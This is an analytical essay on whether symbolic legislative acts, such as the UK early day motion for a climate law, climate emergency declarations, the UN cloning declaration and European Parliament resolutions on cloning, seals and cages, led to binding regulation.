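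The Green New Deal resolution and the Inflation Reduction Act both relied on public investment rather than a cap on emissions, but Senate rules offer a simpler explanation for the act's approach than the resolution's influence. Democrats had only 50 senators and passed the act through a special budget procedure, which needs a simple majority but is restricted to measures on taxes and spending. Joe Manchin, who negotiated the final version, had voted against the Green New Deal in 2019. The resolution and the act are best explained by a growing climate movement within the Democratic Party, which produced the resolution before the party won the presidency and both chambers. The resolution may have influenced the party's plans, but Manchin's vote had more effect on what passed.

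Congress later removed much of the act through the same budget procedure. In July 2025 Republicans ended the credits for electric cars, set early end dates for the wind and solar credits, and postponed the methane charge until 2034. In February 2026 the EPA revoked its 2009 finding and with it the greenhouse gas limits for vehicles, and opponents sued.

Federal climate policy in 2026 still included credits for nuclear power, batteries and carbon capture. It also included a binding law from December 2020 that phases down hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Both parties supported that law, as did manufacturers, who already had substitutes to sell. The Senate approved a related treaty by 69 votes to 27 in 2022. The regulated industry's support seems to have mattered more here than any resolution.

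### The early day motion and the UK's Climate Change Act

The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 is the best candidate for a stepping-stone effect in climate law. The idea came from a conversation in late 2004 between Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, two employees of the campaign group Friends of the Earth. Worthington disliked targets for a single distant year because a government could let emissions stay high until just before the deadline. A *carbon budget* limits total emissions over several years, so every year counts.

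Williams wrote a two-page draft bill, which MPs from the three main parties presented on 7 April 2005, just before a general election. On 24 May the former minister Michael Meacher tabled an early day motion calling for such a bill, with annual cuts of 3%. The motion was signed by 415 MPs, three of whom withdrew (UK Parliament, 2005), leaving 412 of the 646 MPs, or 64%.

The government was not already preparing a climate law when the campaign began. Carter and Childs recount in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur* that the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, rejected the need for one, and that David Miliband, who took over in 2006, was also unconvinced at first. Childs helped run the campaign, so the article may give the campaign too much credit, but Miliband also publicly acknowledged Friends of the Earth's "big role".

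A common cause is much harder to rule out. MPs signed because their constituents wrote to them, and about 200 postcards seemed enough to win a signature. The same campaign also lobbied ministers, organised concerts and commissioned research. By the end of August 2006 about 380 MPs had signed, well over half, but the government had still not agreed to a law. On 1 September the Conservative leader, David Cameron, publicly called for a climate bill, as did the Liberal Democrats' environment spokesperson. Within six weeks Miliband announced that there would be one. According to Carter and Childs, Miliband had said privately, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea."

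The timing suggests that competition between the parties moved the government more than the number of signatures did. The signatures may still have helped persuade Cameron, since many Conservative MPs had signed. The economist Nicholas Stern's report on the costs of climate change came out more than two weeks after Miliband's announcement, so it cannot explain the announcement.

Signing did not commit an MP to much. MPs later withdrew three of the 336 signatures on another climate motion from 2005, on small-scale energy generation. Philip Davies signed the motion for a climate law but was among the few Conservatives who opposed the resulting bill, according to The Ecologist's *Why Lilley voted against climate action*. The Commons approved the bill by 463 votes to 3 in October 2008, and at least 51 of the MPs who voted for it had never signed the motion. By then, party leaders' support was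 a better guide to how MPs would vote.

The act's wording also suggests that the draft and the people behind it had more influence than the motion. The act sets five-year carbon budgets instead of requiring cuts of 3% a year. This is close to the original idea of Worthington, whom Miliband had recruited to the team that drafted the act. The independent Committee on Climate Change, which advises on the budgets, had appeared in a model bill that Cameron published in October 2006.

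A second motion, in January 2008, asked the government to strengthen the bill and drew 260 signatures, five of which were later withdrawn. The following month the House of Lords voted 150 to 53 against a target of cutting emissions 80% by 2050. Ministers accepted 80% that October, after the new committee recommended it. The committee, which had staff and expertise, succeeded where the motion had not, although campaigners had kept up the pressure throughout.

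The campaign very probably helped bring about the act. The motion, one of the campaign's tools, probably helped by showing ministers that a law would pass easily. Without a similar campaign, motions on the same subject got far fewer signatures. One that recognised a "climate emergency" in October 2009 got 45, according to UK Parliament's *Climate Change (No. 2)* (2009), and a later one defending the act against removal got 25.

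### The emergency declarations of 2019 and 2020

Ten years after the motion with 45 signatures, the House of Commons declared a climate emergency without a recorded vote. Other parliaments soon did the same, and most of them later had a climate law.

| Legislature | Declaration | Climate law | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK House of Commons | 1 May 2019, no recorded vote | Net-zero target, June 2019 | Ministers had asked for advice on it in October 2018 |
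| Canadian House of Commons | 17 June 2019, 186–63 | Net-Zero Emissions Accountability Act, June 2021 | A carbon-pricing law had passed in 2018 |
| European Parliament | 28 November 2019, 429–225 | European Climate Law, June 2021 | The Commission's next president had promised it in July 2019 |
| New Zealand Parliament | 2 December 2020, 76–43 | Zero Carbon Act, November 2019 | The law came first |

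Work on the British net-zero target began before Labour's motion, so the short gap between the motion and the law suggests more influence than the motion had. The government had asked the Committee on Climate Change for advice the previous October, after the UN scientific panel's report on 1.5°C of warming. Labour's motion called for net-zero emissions before 2050, and a legal target was in force eight weeks later. The committee published its report the day after the Commons vote, so it must have finished nearly all the work beforehand. Ministers then adopted the committee's recommended date of 2050 rather than the earlier date in the motion.

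The environment secretary, Michael Gove, accepted that there was a climate emergency but did not back Labour's demand to declare one, according to RNZ's *UK Parliament declares climate change emergency* (2019). Conservative MPs had reportedly been ordered not to oppose the motion. When the Labour MP Sue Hayman asked how the House could make the government carry out the motion, the Speaker, John Bercow, mentioned only the process of government and "continuing debate", according to Parallel Parliament's *Environment and Climate Change* (2019).

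The law was on its way before the declaration, although the declaration may have made it harder to delay. Protest also created political pressure for both. In Hansard's *Environment and Climate Change* (2019), Jeremy Corbyn, who moved the motion, credited school strikers and Extinction Rebellion with forcing politicians to listen. A Conservative MP replied that a colleague had already introduced a bill for net zero.

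The motion also asked the government to propose, within six months, ways to restore the natural environment. The government introduced an Environment Bill in October 2019, just in time to meet this request, but Stacey (2022), in *The Public Law Paradoxes of Climate Emergency Declarations*, attributes the bill to Brexit, which meant that the UK had to replace EU environmental law and the institutions that enforced it. The declaration more plausibly influenced parliamentary committees to set up a citizens' assembly on climate change that summer. The assembly could only give advice, though, and Extinction Rebellion had already been demanding one.

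The European Parliament's declaration came even later in the process. In July 2019, von der Leyen sought Parliament's votes by promising, among other things, a climate law within 100 days of taking office. She won with only nine votes more than she needed. Parliament declared the emergency in November, the day after approving the rest of her Commission, and she proposed the law in March 2020. Parliament may well have influenced that law, but it had much more leverage in July, when it could have refused her the job.

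On the day of the emergency declaration, Parliament also asked for a 55% cut in emissions by 2030, and the law contains that figure. Von der Leyen had already suggested a cut of between 50% and 55% that July. In October 2020, while negotiating the law, Parliament asked for 60% and did not get it. The declaration may have strengthened the case for the top of von der Leyen's range, but the law was already planned.

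In Canada, the government itself proposed the emergency motion, which mainly recommitted the country to its existing target under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. The day after the vote, the cabinet approved expanding the Trans Mountain oil pipeline, which the government had bought in 2018. Ministers had announced in April that they would decide on the expansion by 18 June, so when the House voted on the emergency, they knew the pipeline decision was due.

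This is the clearest sign of credit-claiming in these cases, because a government about to approve a pipeline had good reason to show that it took climate change seriously. The evidence for a substitution effect is weaker, since the government had wanted the pipeline for years and would probably have approved it anyway. The motion also did not stop later legislation. The 2021 act requires the government to set emissions targets, make plans and report on progress, but the act never mentions the declaration, and Stacey calls it "unconnected" with the declaration. The Liberal Party had promised a net-zero law in the autumn 2019 election campaign, so it is more likely that the same public concern made both the June declaration and the promise attractive.

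New Zealand's parliament passed its main climate law a year before declaring a climate emergency, so the declaration cannot have led to it. The declaration came with a new promise to make government operations carbon neutral by 2025. Nicola Willis, an opposition MP, said the motion used the dramatic word "emergency" but had "zero practical effect". Most of the 16 national, regional and city governments that Stacey compared added references to the emergency to plans already under way, and it was hard to tell what difference the declarations had made.

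### Declarations in court

As of 2022, no court had ruled on the legal effect of a climate emergency declaration, according to Stacey. Such declarations do not give governments the special powers of a legal state of emergency, but people still try to use them in legal disputes. Hertsmere council's documents for a planning appeal over a solar farm include a printout of the May 2019 Commons debate, presumably submitted to help show the need for renewable energy.

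Courts have given little weight to similar statements. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a 2007 case about car emissions, the US Supreme Court mentioned Byrd-Hagel as background. But it held that later Congresses' failure to pass binding limits was not evidence of what Congress had meant by the Clean Air Act decades earlier. In a 2020 case about Heathrow airport, the UK Supreme Court decided that statements by two ministers to Parliament about a net-zero target were not settled government policy, so planning law did not require the government to take them into account.

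A statute is much more useful than a symbolic acknowledgment to someone who wants to sue. In 2022 and again in 2024, Friends of the Earth and other groups persuaded the High Court that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets breached the Climate Change Act. Ministers had to produce new plans both times.

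## Case histories: biotechnology

Britain passed its Climate Change Act three and a half years after MPs began signing a motion for one. In biotechnology, the best candidate for a symbolic step that led to binding regulation took 15 years to do so, and it began in the assembly of an international organisation.

### Recommendation 934 and the Oviedo Convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Parliamentary Assembly consists of members of national parliaments and can only make recommendations to the governments, which decide through the Committee of Ministers. In *Genetic engineering* (January 1982), usually called Recommendation 934, the Assembly made two main requests to the ministers. It asked for a European agreement on which uses of genetic engineering on human beings were legitimate, and for the European Convention on Human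 Rights to include a right to a genetic inheritance free of artificial interference, with exceptions such as the treatment of disease. The Assembly set no deadline, and two months later the British government told an MP that it was still considering the matter, according to Hansard (1982).

By 1984 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers had an expert committee on genetic engineering, which later became a permanent committee on bioethics. The Assembly made further recommendations on human embryos in 1986 and 1989. In June 1990 Europe's justice ministers proposed looking into a convention on bioethics. The Assembly backed the idea in 1991, and the Committee of Ministers then told its experts to draft one. The *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat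 disease, and only if the aim is not to alter any descendants' genomes. States that ratify the convention must provide sanctions for breaches, so it reaches doctors and researchers through national law.

*Genetically engineered human beings* (2017), by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, names Recommendation 934, from 1982, as one of two texts in which the Assembly first drew attention to the convention's subject. But the recommendation was not a draft of the convention. The Assembly had wanted a list of serious diseases that doctors could treat with gene therapy, and it had considered allowing some treatment without consent where a disease would probably pass to a patient's children. The convention contains no such list, and it rules out deliberate genetic changes to future generations. Governments never added the new right to the European Convention on Human Rights.

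Other pressures could have produced a convention. Test-tube babies had raised the question of what researchers could do with embryos, and Britain and Germany passed laws on it in 1990. The European Parliament (1989) had adopted a resolution on genetic engineering and asked the Council of Europe to act. Recommendation 934 probably helped most by getting governments to set up a committee that was still working when they decided they wanted a treaty. Without the recommendation, governments might have started later, but they would have faced the same questions.

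The convention's protocol against human cloning shows the value of that committee. The Assembly had asked governments in 1986 to forbid the cloning of human beings, but little happened for a decade. In February 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and the protocol opened for signature less than 11 months later. Dolly explains the timing much better than the 1986 request does, but governments could move quickly because they already had a convention to attach the protocol to and experts to write it.

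By November 2025, 31 of the 46 member states had ratified the convention, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine had signed without ratifying. Austria, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Malta, Monaco and the United Kingdom had never signed. Many Germans thought the convention gave too little protection to patients who cannot consent to research, while Britain found it too restrictive because it forbids creating embryos for research, which British law allows.

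Only 24 states had ratified the cloning protocol. Denmark and France had ratified the convention but not the protocol, yet both had national laws against all human cloning by 2004, according to *Variations and voids*, a survey of the rules in 30 countries. A state that has not ratified the protocol may therefore still ban cloning.

*The use of new genetic technologies in human beings* (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, 2017) urged the remaining states to ratify the convention, or at least to ban pregnancies with deliberately edited embryos. Only Andorra and Armenia have ratified it since then, and neither was among the six states that had signed it long before 2017 without ratifying it.

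### The UN declaration on human cloning

Dolly also led to negotiations at the United Nations. In 2001 France and Germany asked the General Assembly for a treaty against *reproductive cloning*, in which doctors would implant a cloned embryo to produce a baby. Hardly any government defended reproductive cloning, but governments disagreed about *therapeutic cloning*, in which researchers create a cloned embryo for its stem cells. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, explains that some states feared a ban on reproductive cloning alone would implicitly endorse therapeutic cloning, while states that wanted to pursue therapeutic cloning could not support a ban on both.

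The two camps were almost equal in size. In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to put the treaty off for two years, according to a United Nations press release. The Assembly later shortened the delay to one year. In November 2004 the committee avoided another divisive vote by taking up an Italian proposal for a declaration in place of rival treaty drafts from Costa Rica and Belgium.

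The UN General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Only 44% of the 191 members at the time voted in favour. The declaration called on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it was "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Supporters of a total ban could read this as covering all human cloning, while some other states voted for it because they thought it left that question open.

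Opponents had already said they would ignore the declaration. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) reports that at the committee's vote three weeks earlier, Belgium, China and Sweden all said the text did not bind them. Britain said it would continue to allow therapeutic cloning. Norway, which banned both therapeutic and reproductive cloning, saw no merit in a non-binding declaration.

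Bernard Siegel, a lobbyist who wanted a ban on reproductive cloning only, called the declaration an attempt to "mask" the failure to get a worldwide ban on therapeutic cloning, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. He may be right about the sponsors' motives, but the declaration cannot have prevented the treaty, because negotiators had already given up on it. Any substitution effect would have to appear later, as reluctance to negotiate a treaty again.

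Attempts to secure a binding ban on reproductive cloning resumed in 2007, when a United Nations University report recommended one that left therapeutic research to each state. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, asked a group of experts whether to pursue a convention. Langlois recounts that the group recommended one in 2008, thought it premature in 2009 and returned to the idea in 2010. UNESCO dropped the subject in 2011. Support for a ban had grown by 2015, but no negotiations followed.

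Langlois records that government delegates mostly objected that states' positions had barely changed and that another attempt at a convention would fail in the same way. These objections do not suggest that the declaration had reassured them. The experts considered the existing non-binding texts insufficient, and at a meeting in 2010 one of them asked why Germany and Brazil now thought a convention premature when they had thought it timely in 2001. The old disagreement among states is enough to explain the lack of a treaty, although having the declaration may have made it slightly easier to leave the subject alone.

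Most national bans did not result from the declaration either. *Variations and voids* lists laws from Austria (1992), Denmark (1997), Australia (2002), Belgium (2003) and Canada (2004), all older than the declaration. Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences* reports that more than 50 countries had bans by November 2007, so some may have been passed after the declaration, but several of those were already in preparation before it. Sweden told the legal committee in February 2005 that it was planning a law against reproductive cloning. Brazil, which voted against the declaration, said that its parliament was debating a bill. Brazil's lower house passed that bill six days before the General Assembly adopted the declaration, and the president signed it 16 days after the adoption. Judging by the statute's date alone would wrongly credit the declaration with Brazil's ban.

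The United States had campaigned for the total ban. JURIST's *UN backs US-supported ban on human cloning* (2005) reported that the vote was being presented as a symbolic victory for the Bush administration. The House of Representatives passed bills against all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not, for much the same reason the UN talks had failed. The Pew Charitable Trusts found that twelve states had cloning laws but the federal government had none, and Congress has still not passed a ban.

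### The recombinant-DNA guidelines

The declaration assigned no tasks to anyone. Like the declaration, the American rules on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms, took the place of a statute, but they came with staff, committees and money.

In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone the experiments it considered most dangerous. The following year, scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, turned these into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines sorted experiments by risk, assigned each class a level of laboratory containment, and prohibited several kinds. They were not a symbolic legislative acknowledgment, because Congress did not write them, but they show what a nonbinding measure needs in order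 to have the effect of a law.

NIH enforced its recombinant DNA guidelines through funding. A university that wanted NIH money had to follow them and set up a committee to check its own laboratories. If a researcher broke the rules, NIH could withdraw the grant. Martin Cline, a medical researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost funding after using recombinant DNA in an unauthorised treatment of two patients abroad in 1980. An NIH advisory committee reviewed difficult cases and revised the rules as evidence came in. For most academic scientists, the guidelines worked much like binding regulation, but companies that took no federal money could ignore them.

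That gap was a main argument for a statute. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate the research, and a House bill would have given that role to the health department. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had passed its own ordinance that February, and many scientists wanted any federal law to include preemption, which would bar cities and states from setting stricter rules. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in September 1977. A House committee approved a bill in 1978, but neither chamber voted on it.

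The guidelines may not be the only reason that no law was passed, because the danger had also come to look smaller. Experiments in 1977 suggested that the weakened laboratory bacteria were unlikely to cause epidemics, and that some of the feared gene combinations could also arise in nature. Universities and scientific societies lobbied hard against the bills. By 1982 even the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe described the uncertainties about such experiments as "largely clarified and resolved", and recommended that governments adjust their controls accordingly.

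The guidelines and the new evidence probably worked together to prevent legislation. In early 1977, when fear was highest, the guidelines let Congress wait without leaving university laboratories unsupervised, and within a year new evidence had weakened the case for a statute. Without the guidelines, Congress would have been much more likely to pass a hasty law. They substituted for a statute, but this was hardly a failure of regulation, because NIH could inspect laboratories, revise the rules as it learned more, and punish violations. The guidelines did not cover industry, where NIH had to rely on voluntary compliance.

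Western Europe also began with soft rules but later replaced them. The Council of the European Communities (1982) recommended that member states adopt laws on recombinant-DNA work, after the Commission had dropped a proposal for a binding directive. In 1990 the Community adopted two binding directives on genetically modified organisms. By then governments had a new reason to agree on common rules. The industry was growing, Denmark had its own gene-technology law, and differing national laws would have hindered trade. The recommendation may have accustomed laboratories to notifying the authorities, but trade better explains the timing of the binding rules.

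### Germline editing in the United States

Congress later used its control over spending to block clinical trials of *germline editing*, which changes a person's DNA in a way that their children can inherit. Anyone who wants to test a new treatment on people in the United States must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and can normally begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless it objects. Since December 2015, a *rider*, a condition attached to the yearly spending law, has barred the FDA from acknowledging receipt of any application that involves an embryo with heritable genetic changes. The law treats such an application as never received, so the 30-day period never starts and the trial cannot lawfully begin.

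The rider came eight months after Chinese scientists reported the first editing of human embryos. In November 2018 another Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited. In July 2019, senators from both parties introduced a non-binding resolution calling for international ethical standards, but it never left committee. The rider predated the resolution by more than three years, so the resolution cannot have led to it.

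The rider is effective, but it leaves the FDA with less to do. Because the agency is barred from opening applications, it has no reason to build the expertise to judge them. The ban also lapses if Congress leaves it out of a single spending law. In 2019, a House subcommittee omitted it from a draft, but the full committee put it back.

### The European Parliament and cloned farm animals

The European Parliament spent years asking for a law on animal cloning and eventually got a proposal, but it never became law. On 3 September 2008, Parliament voted 622 to 32, with 25 abstentions, to call on the Commission to propose a ban on cloning animals for food, farming clones, and selling or importing their products. The Commission replied in October and again in December, according to Parltrack's *Resolution on the cloning of animals for food supply*, but did not propose a ban.

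Parliament had a better opportunity in a law it was already negotiating. Earlier in 2008, the Commission had proposed new rules on *novel foods*, which need approval before anyone can sell them. Parliament tried to add restrictions on cloning, but talks with the member states' governments collapsed in March 2011 over food from clones' descendants. Parliament wanted labels on all of it, while the governments would accept labels only on fresh beef. That July, Parliament again requested a ban in a resolution on the Commission's plans for 2012.

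The Commission published two proposals in December 2013, more than five years after the original request. According to Parltrack, one would have suspended the cloning of cattle, pigs, sheep, goats and horses for farming, along with the sale of live clones. The other covered food from clones. Neither would have banned food from the clones' descendants. The Commission published a new proposal on novel foods the same day, which suggests it wanted to keep the cloning dispute from defeating that reform a second time. Parliament's power to block a law the Commission wanted probably did more to produce the proposals than the 2008 resolution did.

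In September 2015 Parliament then voted by 529 to 120, with 57 abstentions, to make the ban permanent and extend it to all farm species, clones' descendants and imports. The European Parliament's *EP wants animal cloning ban extended to offspring and imports* cites the high death rates among clones and the opposition of most EU citizens. The EU's treaties already recognised animals as sentient beings, but this recognition did not settle how far a ban should go. The health commissioner, Vytenis Andriukaitis, called the extension to descendants legally suspect and virtually unenforceable, according to FoodNavigator's *Cloning vote splits EC and European Parliament* (2015).

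Clones' descendants mattered because of trade. Clones are so expensive that farmers rarely eat or sell them and instead use them for breeding. AFP's *EU lawmakers want full animal cloning ban* (2015) reported that the United States, Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay widely used clones' semen and embryos. A ban on clones alone would have affected few farms, but extending it to descendants would have required those countries to trace the ancestry of the meat they exported.

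The novel-foods reform passed that November, so Parliament could no longer delay it to press its demands on cloning. The European Commission (2020) announced in its programme for 2020 that it would withdraw both cloning proposals, because Parliament and the governments had made no progress since 2015 and agreement was not foreseeable. It formally withdrew the food proposal in September 2020, according to Parltrack.

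This request would count as a success in a tally of the Commission's responses, although no law followed. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) notes that food from clones already needed safety approval under the old novel-foods rules. Parliament's 12-year effort did not change the legal position of clones' descendants.

### Addressees, deadlines and opponents

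| Case | Addressee | Deadline | Who opposed binding rules | Binding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation 934 | Committee of Ministers | None | States that found the convention too strict or too weak | A convention that 31 states had ratified by 2025 |
| UN cloning declaration | All member states | None | Each camp opposed the other's treaty | None |
| Recombinant-DNA guidelines | Institutions with NIH funding | Applied at once | Universities and scientific societies | No statute, but enforceable conditions on grants |
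| Farm-animal cloning | European Commission | None in 2008, and in effect 2012 in the second request | The Commission, on descendants and imports | None |

Naming an addressee was not enough to produce binding regulation. The Commission had to answer Parliament and did. The Committee of Ministers took 15 years, but only its work led to a binding text. The cases provide little evidence about deadlines because only one request had one, and the Commission missed it by about a year.

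Opposition distinguishes the cases more clearly. At the UN, almost all participants disliked cloning babies, and in the EU almost all disliked cloning cattle, but the talks failed because participants disagreed about how much further a ban should go. The majorities for the declarations had hidden that disagreement. A narrower ban might still have failed in either place, since EU governments never adopted a position on the 2013 proposals. Negotiators at the Council of Europe faced the same dispute over embryos and got around it by letting each state decide what "human being" meant in the cloning protocol. The Netherlands declared on signing that it meant only a person who had been born. Germany and Britain, which objected to the main convention, stayed out. These arrangements made agreement possible, but left the treaty with large gaps in its membership and different meanings in different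 countries.

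## Case histories: animal welfare

EU governments turned a non-binding declaration on animal welfare into a binding treaty article in less than 18 years. But the article imposes a duty on lawmakers, not on anyone who keeps animals.

### From the Maastricht declaration to Article 13

When European governments signed the Maastricht Treaty in February 1992, they attached a declaration on the protection of animals. It called on the European institutions and member states to pay full regard to animals' welfare when drafting and implementing law on farming, transport, the internal market and research. The declaration had no legal force, and it came from governments rather than a legislature.

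In February 1996 Britain's agriculture minister, Douglas Hogg, called the declaration "a significant advance" and told the Commons that "the time has now come to build on it" (Hansard, 1996). He planned to ask other governments for a protocol that would create a formal legal obligation. They agreed to one in June 1997, a few weeks after Labour had replaced Hogg's party in government. The Irish Times' *Protocol on animal welfare* describes the protocol as a British initiative.

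| Text | In force | Binding? | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht declaration | 1993 | No | "Full regard" for welfare in four policy areas |
| Amsterdam protocol | 1999 | Yes | Described animals as sentient, and added exceptions |
| Article 13 | 2009 | Yes | Added fisheries, technological development and space |

The Maastricht declaration and the 1997 protocol are unusually good evidence of a stepping-stone effect, because a minister said in public that he was using the declaration as a first step, and the protocol reused its wording. Campaigners had been petitioning since before Maastricht for the treaties to recognise animals as sentient, and their pressure contributed to both texts, so governments might have agreed to a protocol in 1997 even without the declaration. The declaration probably made agreement easier, since governments had already accepted most of the text.

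The text also became weaker as it became binding. The declaration had no exceptions, but the protocol and Article 13 both require respect for national laws and customs, particularly those on "religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage", a phrase that protects practices such as bullfighting. The full text of Article 13, reproduced in DRZE's *Animal protection in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, contains no minimum welfare standard and no penalty. Moving the duty from the protocol to an article made it more prominent but no more binding, because an EU protocol has the same legal force as its treaty.

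Psychogiopoulou (2022) explains that clauses like Article 13 cannot be the legal basis for an EU measure, but they make it legitimate to pursue their aims through powers meant for something else. EU lawmakers were already pursuing animal welfare this way before the Maastricht declaration, so the first binding welfare laws did not depend on it. According to Vomacka (2020), the first welfare directives relied on the treaty's article on farm policy and included rules on stunning animals before slaughter (1974) and on battery hens (1986).

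Judges gave the protocol little weight at first. During the foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2001, a Dutch woman named Jippes wanted to vaccinate her sheep and goats, which EU law forbade. The Court of Justice ruled against her and held that animal welfare was not a general principle of EU law. Judges later gave the protocol more weight. In 2020 the court let the Belgian region of Flanders require stunning before ritual slaughter, despite objections from Jewish and Muslim organisations and despite the exception for religious rites.

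*Taking Stock of Art. 13 TFEU in EU Agriculture* acknowledges these rulings but concludes that Article 13 is not driving farm-welfare policy or the revision of legislation, and that its legal force remains in doubt. Article 13 has mostly helped judges interpret existing laws.

Animal-welfare groups can rarely enforce Article 13 TFEU themselves. A private organisation that wants to challenge an EU law in the EU courts normally has to show that the law concerns it directly and individually, which is hard when the law is about the treatment of animals. Compassion in World Farming's *Article 13 TFEU undermined by lack of access to justice* (2014) criticised this and argued that the institutions should at least have to show how they had considered welfare, which Article 13 does not require them to do.

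The recognition of sentience spread to national law. Spain's Ministerio de Derechos Sociales, Consumo y Agenda 2030 said in its *Consulta pública previa anteproyecto de Ley de Grandes Simios* (2024) that a 2021 reform of the civil code took up Article 13's principle. Because of that reform, judges must now consider a pet's welfare when a couple separates, but it did not change how farmers keep hens.

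### The ban on seal products

In September 2006, 425 of the European Parliament's 732 members signed a written declaration asking the Commission to draft a ban on products from harp and hooded seals, with an exception for traditional Inuit hunting. A written declaration worked much like a British early day motion, except that it became Parliament's official position if more than half the members signed. Parliament and the Council banned trade in seal products three years later.

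Before acting on the request, the Commission asked for scientific advice on how hunters killed seals. In July 2008 it proposed a regulation that would have allowed products from countries with humane hunting rules. Parliament and the Council removed that option. The final law allowed sales only from Inuit and other indigenous hunts, with minor exceptions such as non-profit sales from hunts that manage fish stocks. It was therefore closer to the 2006 declaration than to the Commission's proposal, which suggests that Parliament influenced the content of the law.

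It is less clear that the law exists because of the declaration. Campaigners had been showing Europeans pictures of clubbed seals for decades, and the Community had banned the skins of seal pups in 1983, a year after an earlier request from Parliament. Belgium and the Netherlands passed their own bans in 2007. Differing national rules gave the Commission a reason to propose a common one and a legal basis in the EU's powers over the internal market. The declaration may have encouraged the national bans, but the same campaigners were also pressing those governments directly.

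Few people in the EU stood to lose money from the ban. Commercial hunting took place mainly in Canada, which allowed hunters to kill more than 300,000 harp seals in 2006, and on a smaller scale in Norway. Neither country had votes in Parliament or the Council. Both challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization, which accepted in 2014 that public moral concern could justify it but found that its exceptions discriminated unfairly. The EU narrowed the exceptions and kept the ban.

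Parliament approved the seal ban by 550 votes to 49. Its 2021 request on cages had equally broad support, but would have imposed costs on farmers in every member state.

### The promise to end cages

On 10 June 2021, the European Parliament voted 558 to 37, with 85 abstentions, to ask for a phase-out of cages on farms, possibly by 2027. According to the summary in its *Resolution on the European Citizens’ Initiative ‘End the cage age’*, members made their request conditional on an impact assessment, a sufficient transition period, and help for farmers so that production would not move abroad. Twenty days later, the Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023, covering all the species that campaigners had named.

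The vote probably contributed little to that promise. Both came in response to End the Cage Age, a European Citizens' Initiative with about 1.4 million signatures, which the Commission had to answer with or without the vote. It was also already revising its animal-welfare laws. A large majority may have made a refusal more awkward, but three weeks is a very short time to change a policy covering hundreds of millions of animals.

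The Commission had made no proposal by the end of 2023. In a letter of February 2024 it said that it still intended to act but gave no new date, and the initiative's organisers sued. They also asked to see the Commission's file. Apelblat (2026), in *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'*, writes that this request followed reports of lobbying by large farming interests.

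On 25 November 2026, the General Court of the European Union ruled for the organisers on the main point, finding that the Commission had broken the law by not setting a new timeline after the old one expired (*European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’*, 2026). The court refused access to the file. The Commission can still appeal on points of law.

The ruling does not require a ban. The duty to publish a timeline lasts only as long as the Commission intends to act, so the Commission could escape it by openly abandoning the plan. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) warns that the Commission may now avoid giving dates in its answers to future initiatives. The remedy comes from the regulation on citizens' initiatives, not from Parliament's resolution, which gave nobody a right to sue.

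By then the Commission had started to act again. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Fitto, Commissioner Hansen and Commissioner Várhelyi* (2026), the animal-welfare commissioner, Olivér Várhelyi, promised proposals on laying hens and on chickens raised for meat by the end of 2026, and one on pigs in 2027. The Commission's 2027 work programme, published in November, mentioned none of these, according to the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy. The Commission may have left out hens only because it expected to finish that proposal in 2026, but the omission of pigs is harder to explain. Proposals on calves, rabbits and other caged birds still have no date, as Compassion in World Farming's *It's time to end cages* points out, although the 2021 promise included them.

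At the start of December 2026, the Commission had not yet made a formal proposal, but it was expected to present a draft, already leaked, on 9 December. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports that new or refurbished egg farms would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect, while existing ones would have 12 years. If the law took effect in 2028, existing farms could use cages until 2040, 13 years after the date Parliament suggested. The draft would also end the routine killing of male chicks, about 330 million a year.

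The leaked cost estimates look small. They put the extra cost at about 0.3 cents per egg, including 0.1 cents for the chicks, and the rise in the retail price at about 0.53%. But some 135.2 million hens, 34.5% of the EU flock, were still in cages in 2025, which implies a total of about 392 million hens. If each lays around 300 eggs a year and the estimate is an average over all eggs, ending cages would cost producers roughly:

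392 million × 300 × €0.002 ≈ €235 million a year

Shoppers would hardly notice their share of this cost. The farms that still use cages would have to pay for new buildings. Many bought their current cages to comply with an earlier EU law, which banned smaller, barren ones from 2012. These farms have a much stronger reason to lobby than shoppers do. Várhelyi's remarks reflect their concerns, with promises of time to adapt, financial support and equivalent standards for imports.

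### Great apes in Spain

On 25 June 2008, the environment committee of Spain's lower house approved a non-binding proposal on great apes. It urged the government to support the Great Ape Project, a campaign for basic rights for apes, and to ban experiments on apes, trade in them and their use in shows. According to news reports at the time, new legislation was expected within a year. Spain still had no great apes law 18 years later.

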